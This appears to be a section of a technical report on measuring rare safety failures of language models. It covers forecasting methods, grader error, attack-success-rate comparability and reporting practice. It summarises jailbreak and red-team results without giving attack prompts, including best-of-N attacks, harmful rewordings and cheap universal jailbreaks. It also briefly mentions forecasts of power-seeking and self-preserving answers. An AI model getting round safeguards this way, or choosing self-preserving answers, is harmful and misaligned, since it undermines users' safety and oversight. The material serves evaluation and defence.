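Even perfect estimates of θ for every prompt on a test list don't cover the prompts that users will send later. The more prompts a model receives, the higher the failure rate of the riskiest one is likely to be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) forecasts how fast that highest rate rises.

They convert each prompt's θ into a score, ψ = −log(−log θ), which rises with θ and spreads out the very small values. They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums such as the worst flood in a century. It suggests that, among the highest scores, the share S(ψ) of prompts that score above ψ roughly follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

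log S(ψ) = a · ψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The slope a is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores. To find the score that one prompt in n exceeds, they set S to 1/n and solve:

Q(n) = −(log n + b) / a

Converting back with θ = exp(−exp(−Q)) gives the forecast. Each time n grows tenfold, the logarithm of θ shrinks towards zero by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a θ above 0.0001% and one in 1,000 has a θ above 0.01%. The logarithm shrinks by a third between the two, so shrinking it by another third gives the forecast that one in 10,000 prompts has a θ above about 0.2%.

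| Number of prompts | Highest θ to expect | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | test |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | test |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest θ among up to 90,000. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives only that figure, but the share across all test sizes was 72%. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed must often have been wrong by a factor of thousands.

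The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. A safety forecast is better too high than too low. The results for other kinds of behaviour were mixed. Jones and colleagues also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a power-seeking or self-preserving answer to multiple-choice questions under 100,000 sets of operator instructions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the simpler method. When no instructions in the test had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast, the average errors rose to 0.14 and 0.18.

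Estimating θ by sampling for thousands of prompts takes too many replies, so Jones and colleagues based most of their forecasts about dangerous substances on the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. That probability leaves out every other way of giving the same information. A developer with access to the weights could use importance sampling to account for the others. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 replies per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term. Forecasts based on these counts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average.

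Angell and colleagues tried a simpler forecast that does not fit a line. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts with a θ of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a higher θ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

If 1% of the test prompts have a θ above 10%, for example, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 new prompts will too. Forecasts made from 30% of 7,725 reworded requests matched the results for the other 70% well. That was a fairly easy test, because each original request had 25 rewordings and a random split almost always puts some of them on both sides. The formula also can't forecast anything worse than what the test contained. If no test prompt has a θ above 10%, F is 1 and the forecast is zero, even for a billion new prompts. Jones and colleagues' line can be extended beyond the highest observed value, but the forecast holds only if the pattern in the top ten scores continues.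 They checked it for deployments up to about a thousand times the size of the test, and billions of prompts would be well beyond that range.

### How many replies before the first unsafe one?

In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) predict how many replies to a prompt it will take to get the first unsafe one. If the replies are independent, the distribution of this number, T, depends only on θ, the probability that a reply is unsafe. If θ is 1%, T averages 100, but a tester can be 90% sure only that the first 10 replies will all be safe. If θ is 0.1%, T averages 1,000, and the tester can be 90% sure only of the first 105.

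For many prompts, no unsafe reply appears within any practical number of attempts. Davidov and colleagues treat these prompts as medical researchers treat patients who are still alive when a trial ends, whose survival time is known only to be longer than the trial. They train a model to predict T, the number of replies it takes to get an unsafe one, from the prompt. They then correct its predictions using a separate set of prompts and a limited number of replies. This gives a lower bound on T for a new prompt, such as "at least 40 replies", that should hold for 90% of prompts. Getting the bound takes one run of the prediction model and no replies, so a service could use it to decide which prompts need stricter checks.

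One test of the method used Llama 3.2 1B and RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of 99,442 half-sentences for a model to complete. An automatic classifier labelled about 30 million replies as toxic or not. The corrected bounds held for close to 90% of prompts at every budget tested, and without the correction the bounds were unnecessarily low. However, a small model completing sentences is very different from a commercial chatbot refusing dangerous requests, and toxic completions are probably much more common than the failures developers worry about most.

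The 90% is an average over all prompts, so the bound could be right for nearly all harmless prompts and wrong for most of the dangerous ones, and still hold 90% of the time. Davidov and colleagues warn against assuming that the 90% applies to prompts picked out for their especially high or low bounds. A service that relaxed its checks for the prompts with the highest bounds would be making that mistake.

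### New wordings and new users

An importance sampling estimate covers one exact prompt under one set of settings, so it requires no assumption about what people will ask later, but it can't be applied to a slightly different prompt. To measure how much wording matters, Angell and colleagues had Grok-3, a model from xAI, write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 StrongREJECT requests and estimated θ for each one. The first two columns of numbers below are for a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes. The last two are from a check with ordinary sampling on 100 requests.

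| Model | Estimated θ, original wording | Estimated θ, riskiest of 25 rewordings | Requests with a harmful reply in 100, original wording | With the riskiest rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 0.00009% | 19% | 5% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00001% | 28% | 11% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.02% | 45% | 17% | 64% |

Picking the highest of 25 uncertain estimates tends to exaggerate the effect, and the lowest rates in the table are far too small to check by counting. In the ordinary sampling, which doesn't depend on either, the riskiest rewording made a harmful reply within 100 attempts about four to six times as common.

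Rare wordings can therefore account for most of the harm. Suppose a million people ask the same question, and θ is one in a million for the usual wording and 19% for an unusual one. If everyone uses the usual wording, the model gives one harmful reply on average. If one person in 1,000 uses the unusual wording, the model gives about 190. A test of a few hundred prompts would probably not include the unusual wording.

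The forecasts work only if the test prompts come from the same mix as the later ones, which Jones and colleagues and Davidov and colleagues both assume. Jones and colleagues suggest building the test from past usage or a small trial release, which makes sense for ordinary users, whose questions probably change slowly. But Jones and colleagues also assume that attackers don't adapt to the model, which is much harder to defend. Once an attacker finds a wording that works and shares it, that wording can go from one prompt in a million to one in a hundred within days, and a forecast based on last month's prompts will be far too low.

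## How much of the variation comes from the grader?

In large tests the grader is usually another language model that also picks its words at random, so it can call the same reply harmful on one run and harmless on the next. A recorded change may therefore come from the grader rather than the tested model. Kadadekar's hand check confirmed 17 of 63 apparent changes, which suggests that the grader's share of the variation can be large.

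### Grading the same reply twice

Tamba looked at aisev, the open-source safety-testing program of Japan's AI Safety Institute. The program called its grader without setting a temperature or a seed, so the provider applied its default temperature of 1.0. Verdicts on items near the pass mark changed between identical runs, and on some of these items disagreement reached about 50% over 20 runs, as much as a coin toss would produce. A tester who ran the program only once would not have known that these verdicts could change.

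Tamba made 690 calls to models from two providers, using five sampling set-ups. Temperature 0 reduced the changes, but they persisted on one or two of the seven borderline items mentioned earlier, even with forced greedy decoding. Because these items were borderline, the results don't show how often changes occur on ordinary replies, many of which are plain refusals.

Other graders show a similar pattern. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1 mini. At temperature 0, GPT-4.1 mini still changed its verdict on 7 of 29 questions.

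Larsen separated the grader's noise from the model's by looking only at identical replies, where any difference in labels comes from the grader. The replies were the greedy ones from the four-model study described earlier, and the grader, Claude 3.5 Haiku, ran at its default temperature of 1.0. Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same text five times for 643 requests, and Haiku's labels for the five copies differed on one of those requests (0.2%). Qwen 2.5 7B did the same for 154 requests, and Haiku's labels differed on nine (5.8%).

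At least nine of Qwen's 81 flips at temperature 0 came from the grader, Haiku. If Haiku were equally inconsistent on the other 722 requests, grader noise alone would produce about 51 flips. Nine cases are too few for a precise estimate, and the plausible range is from about a third of the 81 flips to all of them.

Small grading errors can make a consistent model appear to flip. If a model refused every request every time and the grader mislabeled a random 1% of refusals, 18.2% of requests would appear to flip over 20 replies, by the flip formula given earlier. Larsen's average for real models was 24.9%.

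### When two graders disagree

Larsen also had a second grader, Llama 3.1 70B, label the replies of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The two graders gave the same label to 89.1% of 35,005 replies. That sounds high, but both called most replies refusals and would often have agreed by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

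The graders would agree 71.2% of the time by chance if each kept its own totals for the three labels but assigned them at random. This gives κ = (0.891 − 0.712) / (1 − 0.712) = 0.62, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

The rare labels matter most for safety. Llama 70B labeled 1,955 replies fully compliant and Haiku labeled 2,915, but they agreed on only 1,417, or 41% of the replies that at least one of them labeled fully compliant. For the same replies, a tester using Llama 70B would report a compliance rate of 5.6%, and one using Haiku would report 8.3%.

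*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme case of agreement by chance. Graders labeled the same replies in six languages. On requests for advice in fields such as finance, one grader's labels for whether the model had refused matched across languages 99.89% of the time, but a chance-corrected score similar to kappa was 0.00. Almost none of the replies were refusals, so the labels were nearly guaranteed to match. Chance-corrected scores can also be misleadingly low when one label dominates, so the paper also reports raw agreement.

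The choice of grader also affected Larsen's flip rates. Llama 3.1 8B flipped on 32% of requests when Llama 70B graded the replies and 27.3% when Haiku did. When Larsen kept only replies on which both graders agreed, the flip rate for the two tested models fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. Larsen points out that this drop doesn't measure grader noise, because excluding disputed replies also excludes borderline answers that the models really gave.

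### Noise in a verdict, bias in an average

Random grader errors matter a lot for a single prompt but partly cancel out over a long list of prompts. A grader that is consistently too strict or too lenient, however, shifts the overall result.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) measured both effects on 141 replies from four commercial models to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. Differences between the three graders accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and their disagreements about particular replies accounted for another 16.7%. Noise from repeating the same grading call accounted for less than 0.5%, partly because the design averaged over many calls.

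The instructions given to the grader can matter as much as the choice of model. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) reports that the measured rate of harmful replies moved by up to 24.2 percentage points across 12 versions of the grading instructions, all tested on one grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Messing found that wording had almost no effect on average, probably because the versions in that study all had to keep the same rubric.

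### How false alarms accumulate

Grader errors do the most damage when one harmful reply counts as success. If the false-positive rate f is the chance that the grader calls a harmless reply harmful, and its errors are independent, a request that never gets a harmful reply will still count as broken after N attempts with probability

1 − (1 − f)ᴺ

With f = 1% and 100 attempts, this gives the 63% chance from the earlier example of 100 genuine refusals. If f falls to 0.01%, the grader still marks 63% of perfectly safe requests as broken after 10,000 attempts.

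To wrongly count fewer than 5% of safe requests as broken, a grader needs a false-positive rate below about 0.05% with 100 attempts per request, and below about five in a million with 10,000. By the rule of three, confirming the second rate would require roughly 600,000 replies that people had checked and found harmless, with no false alarms from the grader.

Systematic grader errors affect requests more unevenly than random ones. A grader that always mistakes one style of refusal for compliance will count every request refused in that style as broken, perhaps on the first attempt, without affecting the other requests.

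*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* graded attacks on 50 requests in four ways. A phrase search counted 100% of the requests as broken, a trained classifier 80%, a language model following a detailed rubric 50%, and manual inspection about 42%. The gap was even wider for attacks that translate a request into a rarely used language, which scored 96.0% with the phrase search and 2.7% with the rubric. In 31 of 50 replies examined from one model, the model had only translated the request back into English.

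*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports a larger check, with human labels for 6,642 replies that an automatic grader had flagged as harmful. In one comparison, best-of-N appeared to be the strongest attack, but it was the weakest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. Four other graders did little better than chance on a selection of these replies that was half harmful and half harmless. They would do better in an ordinary test, because this sample excluded replies that the first grader recognised as refusals. False alarms are less of a problem for the figures from Hughes and colleagues, who checked flagged replies by hand.

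### Correcting for known error rates

If the grader's error rates are known, a tester can work backwards from the observed rate. The grader flags harmful replies at its true-positive rate and harmless ones at its false-positive rate, so

observed rate = θ · true-positive rate + (1 − θ) · false-positive rate

Solving for θ gives

θ = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

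This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978. If a grader flags 50 of 1,000 replies, catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones, then the estimated share of harmful replies is θ = (5% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) ≈ 3.4%. That means about 34 replies were harmful. The grader caught about 31 of them, and the other 19 or so flags were false alarms.

The grader's error rates come from a calibration set, a sample of replies that both people and the grader have labelled, so they are uncertain too. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. If the calibration set in the example had 100 harmful and 200 harmless replies, the 95% interval for θ would run from 0.2% to 5.9%. An ordinary Wilson interval that ignored the grader's errors would be narrower, from 3.8% to 6.5%,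 but would exclude the corrected estimate of 3.4%.

Most of the interval's width comes from having only 200 harmless replies in the calibration set. With 2,000 and the same error rates, the interval would shrink to between 1.9% and 5.3%. Grading more test replies would narrow it much less. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot to decide how many replies of each kind people should label.

The correction works badly in three situations:

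- **Failures are rarer than false alarms.** If the same grader flags 1% of replies, the formula gives a θ of −1.1%. The tester can conclude only that θ is low.
- **The grader is weak.** The bottom of the fraction is then small, and dividing by it magnifies every error. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a grader for biology questions where it was only 0.09 on one model's answers, so any error on the top grew about elevenfold.
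- **The error rates come from another model.** Suppose the false-positive rate is 2% on model A's replies and 4% on model B's. If B never gives a harmful reply, a correction with A's rates still gives B a failure rate of 2.3%. In one of Fiedler's comparisons, borrowed rates gave a confident answer that pointed in the wrong direction.

Larsen's identical replies show that the last problem is realistic for safety tests, since the same grader was far less consistent on Qwen's text than on Llama's.

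Best-of-N results need extra care because false positives accumulate over the attempts. Suppose 70% of requests count as broken after 100 attempts, and the grader has a 1% false-positive rate per attempt and never misses a request that is really broken. It would then wrongly mark 63.4% of safe requests as broken. Using 63.4% as the false-positive rate in the formula gives a corrected figure of 18%. If the per-attempt rate were 0.9%, the corrected figure would be 26%, and if it were 1.1%, 9%. Few calibration sets are big enough to tell these per-attempt rates apart.

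### Settings, repeats and human review

The simplest remedy is to fix the grader's settings. A tester can set the temperature to 0 where the provider allows it, and record the exact model version and grading instructions with the results. Many newer commercial models no longer accept a temperature setting, and Kimi K2.6, an open Chinese model, rejects a temperature of 0, according to *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026). Running an open grader with batch-invariant kernels avoids the problem. But a grader with fixed settings can still misread a reply, and at temperature 0 it will misread it every time.

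Grading each reply several times reduces random errors. If a grader is wrong 10% of the time on some reply, the majority of three gradings is wrong 2.8% of the time and the majority of five 0.9%. *Safer or Luckier?* recommends repeating and averaging runs for graders that change their votes at temperature 0. If the grader flags a reply half the time, a majority vote is still equally likely to go either way, so recording how often the grader flagged it is more informative. Tamba suggests that testing programs report this kind of disagreement alongside the scores.

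In best-of-N tests, regrading only the flagged replies takes little extra work. If a reply must be flagged twice to count, a random false-positive rate of 1% falls to 0.01%, and the share of safe requests marked as broken after 100 attempts falls from 63% to 1%. However, a grader with a 90% chance of catching each harmful reply then confirms only 81% of them.

Repeats can't remove errors that the grader makes consistently, so Messing recommends using several different graders. In the AILuminate test, three graders with three versions of the instructions cut the standard error by 49% compared with a single grading call per reply. Adding two more versions and eight repeats of every call cut it by only another 5%. Different graders can still share mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which graders agreed almost unanimously but were usually wrong according to the human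 labels.

A person can read every flagged reply to weed out false alarms. In the example with 50 flags, this would find about 31 harmful replies, with a 95% interval from 2.2% to 4.4%. That interval is narrower than the one from 300 calibration labels and takes a sixth of the reading. Longer tests require much more reading. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a best-of-N test with 1.59 million replies would produce nearly 16,000 false alarms. Testers can reduce the reading by stopping at each request's first confirmed hit, or by regrading flagged replies before anyone reads them.

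People also make mistakes and disagree about what counts as harmful. For *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with them on 95%.

Reading only the flagged replies also misses any harmful ones that the grader passed as safe. In the example, about three of the 950 unflagged replies would be harmful, and a person who read 100 of the 950 at random would have roughly a 70% chance of finding none of them. The reviewed count is therefore a minimum, and estimating how many more harmful replies there are requires the grader's true-positive rate.

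## When can two published failure rates be compared, and what must a report state?

Published attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.5 range from about 2% to 63%. The 63% is the rate after 100 attempts on the Gray Swan prompt injection benchmark described earlier. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a Cisco report, gives 2.2% for attacks that fit in one message and 11.2% for attacks spread over a conversation. All three figures may be accurate, since the tests differed in what the attacker wanted, how many attempts were allowed and how the testers graded the replies. If a reader compares one of these figures with another model's rate, the difference may come from the tests rather than the models.

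### What makes two rates comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many comparisons of attack success rates don't support the conclusions people draw from them. They treat each published rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability is defined only once the tester specifies what counts as a harmful reply, which population of requests the test represents, and what the attacker can do, including how many attempts they get.

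They then give two conditions that together make a comparison meaningful. Conceptual coherence means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing, and measurement validity means that each published rate is a good estimate of its own probability. They give the example of a drug trial in which 65% of patients on a new drug survive for two years and 40% of patients on the old treatment survive for three. We can't tell from these figures whether the new drug is better, and recruiting more patients would not help.

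The term "attack success rate" (ASR) is easy to misread because it sounds like the share of attempts that succeed. ASR@50 is the share of requests that get at least one harmful reply in 50 attempts. If a tester makes 50 attempts at each of 100 requests, and every request gets exactly one harmful reply, 2% of the attempts succeeded but ASR@50 is 100%.

Some comparisons that break the first condition can still show which model is worse. Suppose two models face the same requests, attack and grader. Model A gives a harmful reply to 40% of requests on one attempt, and model B to 20% within 100 attempts. The share of requests that get at least one harmful reply can't fall as attempts increase, so A is worse at every number of attempts from 1 to 100. If A's rate on one attempt were 20% and B's rate within 100 were 40%, we couldn't rank the models from those rates alone.

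### 89% against 31%

The main example in Chouldechova and colleagues' paper is Huang and colleagues' comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an older open model from Meta. One attack had a success rate of 89% and the other 31%. For the 89% figure, Huang and colleagues drew eight replies under each of 49 sampling settings for each request, and kept the reply that looked most successful out of the 392. For the 31% figure, they drew one reply per request.

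A request with a failure rate θ of only 1% has a 98% chance of producing at least one harmful reply in 392 draws, so the extra draws could explain much of the gap between the two scores. The attack with the lower score generated up to 500 versions of each prompt while it ran. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that testing 392 of those versions would have been a closer match.

They also checked whether the harmful replies came from the sampling settings or from the repeated draws. They drew 49 replies to each of 100 requests under every setting, using Llama 2 models of two sizes. On a single draw, about 20% of requests got a harmful reply at every setting except the highest temperatures. The share of requests that got at least one harmful reply in 49 draws rose with temperature.

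This can happen because a higher temperature lowers θ for many requests while raising it slightly above zero for others. Suppose 20 of 100 requests always get a harmful reply and the other 80 never do. The success rate is then 20% with either one draw or 49. If instead 18 always get one and the other 82 have a θ of 2.4%, the rate is still 20% on one draw but about 75% within 49 draws.

An attack can also look better than no attack because it was given more attempts. Chu and colleagues tested 17 attacks on eight models with about 50 attempts per request, but their baseline was a single reply to each plain request. Chouldechova and colleagues later sent the same 160 plain requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at temperature 2, and 83% got at least one harmful reply. In Chu and colleagues' tests, the best attack scored 88% on that model and most of the others scored below 60%. The two teams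 used different graders, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, but many of the attacks appear to have done no better than repeating the plain request. Chouldechova and colleagues want anyone who publishes a best-of-many figure to show that the attack beats plain repetition.

### Requests that aren't harmful and graders that aren't even-handed

Matching the number of attempts isn't enough if the requests don't represent what the test is supposed to measure. The list of 160 requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. Plain requests from the list got "harmful" replies between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in the political activities category and judged that answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven would be borderline, and answering two would break no rule. A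 high success rate in that category is therefore weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

A grader can also bias a comparison between two models when it is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each give harmful replies half the time and the grader labels 80% of each model's replies correctly, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. It follows that the grader catches 90% of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones. For the second model, these rates are 76% and 16%. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend publishing the grader's error rates separately for each model and each attack.

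### Rankings that depend on the number of attempts

Even when two tests use the same requests, grader and number of attempts, the ranking they produce may hold only for that number of attempts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, two attacks on GPT-4.1 mini had swapped ranks by the 15th attempt. Someone choosing between them for a safety test would therefore pick one if a paper reported only ASR@1 and the other if it reported only ASR@15, though both figures would be correct.

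The number of replies sampled per request can also change which model looks safer. In tests by Angell and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B switched ranks at about 1,000 replies per request. One greedy reply per request would show a tie, a few random replies would show Llama as safer, and 10,000 would show Qwen as safer.

The better choice between those two models depends on who will use them. If most users will ask only once, the rate on one attempt is the relevant figure, and Llama looks safer. If the service expects automated attacks, Qwen looks safer, at least against plain requests. Publishing the success rate at several numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10 and 100, lets readers pick the rate that fits their case.

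### What recent tests disclose

Two reports from May 2026 show how much sampling details can vary. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, for FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group. The model blocked every direct harmful request, but three kinds of attack succeeded 99.6% to 100% of the time. Conley and Chang's report for Cisco covers 15 commercial models. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection.

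| Detail | FAR.AI on DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Cisco on 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | Not stated | 2,006 single prompts per model; 6,986 conversation attacks in total |
| Replies per request | Not stated | One for single prompts |
| Temperature and seeds | Not stated | Not stated |
| Stopping rule | Not stated | Not stated |
| Grader | Not stated | Left outside the report's scope |
| Intervals | None | Approximate 95%, from the textbook formula |

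The missing details matter little for FAR.AI's main conclusion. A jump from 0% to nearly 100% is too large to be chance, and grading errors could produce it only if the grader were almost useless. The details matter more for the claim that the model blocked every direct request. If 99.6% is a simple share of graded replies, there were at least 223 replies, because one miss among fewer would round to 99.5% or less. If the direct test was the same size, with one reply per request, the model's average failure rate could still be as high as 1.3%.

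*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) reported similar results for another open Chinese model. Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct requests and with up to 99.4% under attack. The 0% and 0.3% alone don't show that DeepSeek is better at refusing direct requests. One harmful reply in 360 and ten in 3,600 would both round to 0.3%, but the exact 95% interval is 0.007% to 1.5% for the first and 0.13% to 0.51% for the second. "Up to" means that 99.4% is the highest of several results, so it should be compared with another test's highest result, not its average.

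Cisco reports its figures in enough detail for readers to check what they can support. Conley and Chang found that some models ranked very differently on single-prompt tests than on conversation tests. GPT-5.4 failed on 2.7% of single prompts and 24.7% of conversation attacks, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite failed on about 34% of single prompts and 7.9% of conversation attacks. They conclude that single-prompt tests can't substitute for conversation tests.

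The changes can't be only the effect of letting an attacker keep going, because the rates of all three Nova models fell by 26 to 35 percentage points. If the conversations had only added further attempts at the same requests, with the same grading, no model's rate could have fallen. The two tests must therefore also differ in their requests, their attacks or their grading.

The intervals for the conversation attacks are probably too narrow as well. Each model faced about 466 of these attacks, and the full set averaged 4.8 attacks per conversation. The margin on Claude Opus 4.5's 11.2% is about 2.9 points either way if the attacks are treated as independent, but it would be about 4.9 if results within a conversation had a correlation of 0.5. Conley and Chang do warn against relying on the smallest groups. Most combinations of a model and a topic have only five attacks, so a model that withstood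 all five could still fail 45% of the time.

They suggest holding back a new model if its rate rises by more than three points on any of the attack types or topics with the highest rates, but this rule deserves more caution. They chose three points because the widest margin of error for any model's overall single-prompt rate was 2.1 points. That margin comes from 2,006 prompts, though, and one attack type has far fewer. With 200 prompts drawn independently for each test and a true rate of 37.5%, an unchanged model would appear to get worse by more than three points in about 27% of comparisons. Reusing the same prompts would make these false alarms less common.

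### Minutes and dollars

Some reports measure the attacker's effort instead of a success rate. Struppek and colleagues estimate that their three attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 15, 45 and 150 minutes to prepare. Somebody had shared the quickest one on social media for the previous DeepSeek model, and it worked on every request in the new test.

Time is hard to turn into a failure rate because it doesn't show how many attempts were made. Suppose a launch-day post announces that someone broke a new model in 15 minutes. If they typed 15 attempts and stopped at the first harmful reply, the 95% interval for the success rate of their attempts runs from 0.17% to 23%. If they ran a script that made 5,000 attempts before the first success, the interval runs from 0.0005% to 0.07%, which doesn't overlap the first.

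FAR.AI's July 2026 summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, compares models by the estimated cost of finding a "universal jailbreak", a single attack that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as chemical weapons. For xAI's Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find one that worked in every field. The researchers found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimate that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. This measure has the advantage of including the cost of failed attempts, but it measures something different from a success rate. A model that gave in to hundreds of attacks on 70% of requests each would have no universal jailbreak by this definition.

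*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), a technical report, is a good example of fuller disclosure. It gives the model names, the two-week testing period, the reasoning level for each model, the number of requests (360, in five fields) and the grader's make-up. The researchers also checked the grader against 600 human-labelled replies. The grader wrongly flagged 2.3% of unsuccessful attacks and missed 23.6% of successful ones.

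If those error rates held for every attack, an attack that worked on every request would score about 76%, barely above the three-quarters threshold, and one that worked on 90% would score 69% and not count. Unless later checks recovered the misses, the definition is much stricter than it sounds, and some models may be cheaper to break than the prices suggest. The error rates may differ between attacks, though, since the researchers chose many of the 600 replies to balance flagged and unflagged cases.

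The researchers first screened Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning and the other models at higher levels. More reasoning generally makes a model harder to break, so the lower setting should have put the two strongest models at a disadvantage. The difference therefore does not undermine the ranking.

### Ten details to report

A reader needs the following details to judge whether two failure rates are comparable. Most of the reasons for needing them come from results described earlier in this report.

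| Detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and test dates | Providers can change the model behind a name. |
| Interface, including any added instructions or filters | Claude Opus 4.1 refused one request 15 times out of 15 on its website and never through the programming interface. |
| Temperature and reasoning level, or "not settable" | In Cisco's conversation attacks, Grok 4.1 Fast failed 88.3% of the time with reasoning off and 43.5% with it on. |
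| Seeds, where the tester can set them | Repeats with one seed may be copies of a single reply. On open models, recorded seeds let other people reproduce the replies. |
| Number, source and wording of requests | Ordinary rewordings can change θ by several orders of magnitude. |
| Replies per request | This was the difference behind the 89% and the 31%. |
| Stopping rule | Dividing one by the number of attempts up to the first harmful reply overestimates a 1% rate, at about 4.7% on average. |
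| All counts, per request, including errors and blocked replies | With M replies to each request, readers can estimate the success rate for any number of attempts up to M. |
| Grader, its settings and its error rates | In one study, a phrase search counted every request as broken, and manual inspection about 42%. |
| Interval method, and whether it covers only these requests or similar ones too | The textbook formula gives a range of 0% to 0% when no reply is harmful. |

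The counts are the most useful item to report because readers can use them to correct many of the other problems. Chouldechova and colleagues found that definitions of success rates were often ambiguous and that the published code often left out the calculation. They had to run new experiments because the data saved from earlier experiments weren't detailed enough. Saving a file with one row per reply takes almost no effort during a test, and nobody can reconstruct it afterwards.

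Official guidance covers only some of this. In January 2026, NIST announced a voluntary draft guide, AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Its three parts are on choosing objectives and benchmarks, where the table's choice of requests belongs; running the tests, where the model settings belong; and analysing and reporting the results, where the counts and intervals belong.

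The draft covers automated benchmarks, and NIST expects to write further guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. Stopping rules and numbers of attempts matter most when a person or program keeps trying until a model fails, rather than running through a fixed list once. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI evaluation, explicitly excludes attack testing, including automated checks of refusals. It also excludes the interpretation of results. Testers who measure refusals can use the general advice, but they will have to decide for themselves how to report repeated attempts.

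NIST's distinction between a fixed list of questions and the broader population, described earlier, also matters when comparing intervals. If one developer's interval applies only to the requests it tested and another's applies to the broader population, the second interval will usually be wider even when the two tests are equally good.

### Two hundred calls

Suppose a tester can afford 200 calls to a new commercial model and wants to know how often it helps with phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords. Showing that a 2% failure rate is lower than a rival's 4% would take about 1,140 replies from each model, so the tester does not compare models. Sending one request 200 times would give a good estimate of the failure rate for that request but almost no information about phishing requests in general.

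The tester instead draws 160 requests at random from a published list of 600 and plans to send each one once. If no reply is harmful, the 95% upper limit on the average failure rate will be about 1.9%. The tester will use the other 40 calls to send the first four requests that get a harmful reply ten more times each, and will leave any spare calls unused. Two people will read every reply, and a reply will count as harmful only if both say so. The tester writes all this down before making the first call.

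Three of the 160 replies are harmful. In the repeats, those three requests get 9, 2 and 0 harmful replies out of ten. The write-up takes three sentences:

> On 1 December 2026 we sent Model M (version 2026-11-20) 160 phishing requests, drawn at random from a published list of 600. We sent each request once through the model's API, at high reasoning effort and with no added instructions. The API does not accept a temperature or a seed. Two people read every reply, and both judged the same three of the 160 harmful (1.9%, 95% Wilson interval 0.6% to 5.4%). As planned beforehand, we then sent each of those three requests ten more times and got 9, 2 and 0 harmful replies. We did not use the last ten of our 200 calls.

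The same data could support very different headlines. Pooling all 190 replies gives 14 harmful ones, or 7.4%, about four times the right figure, because the tester repeated only requests that had already failed. "Harmful replies up to 90% of the time" would also be true, but only of one request. The repeat counts leave out the reply that got each request selected, since including it would push the rates up. The repeats were useful because they showed that one of the three requests reliably gets phishing help. The request with no further harmful replies may have a low θ, although ten refusals can't rule out a rate as high as 26%.

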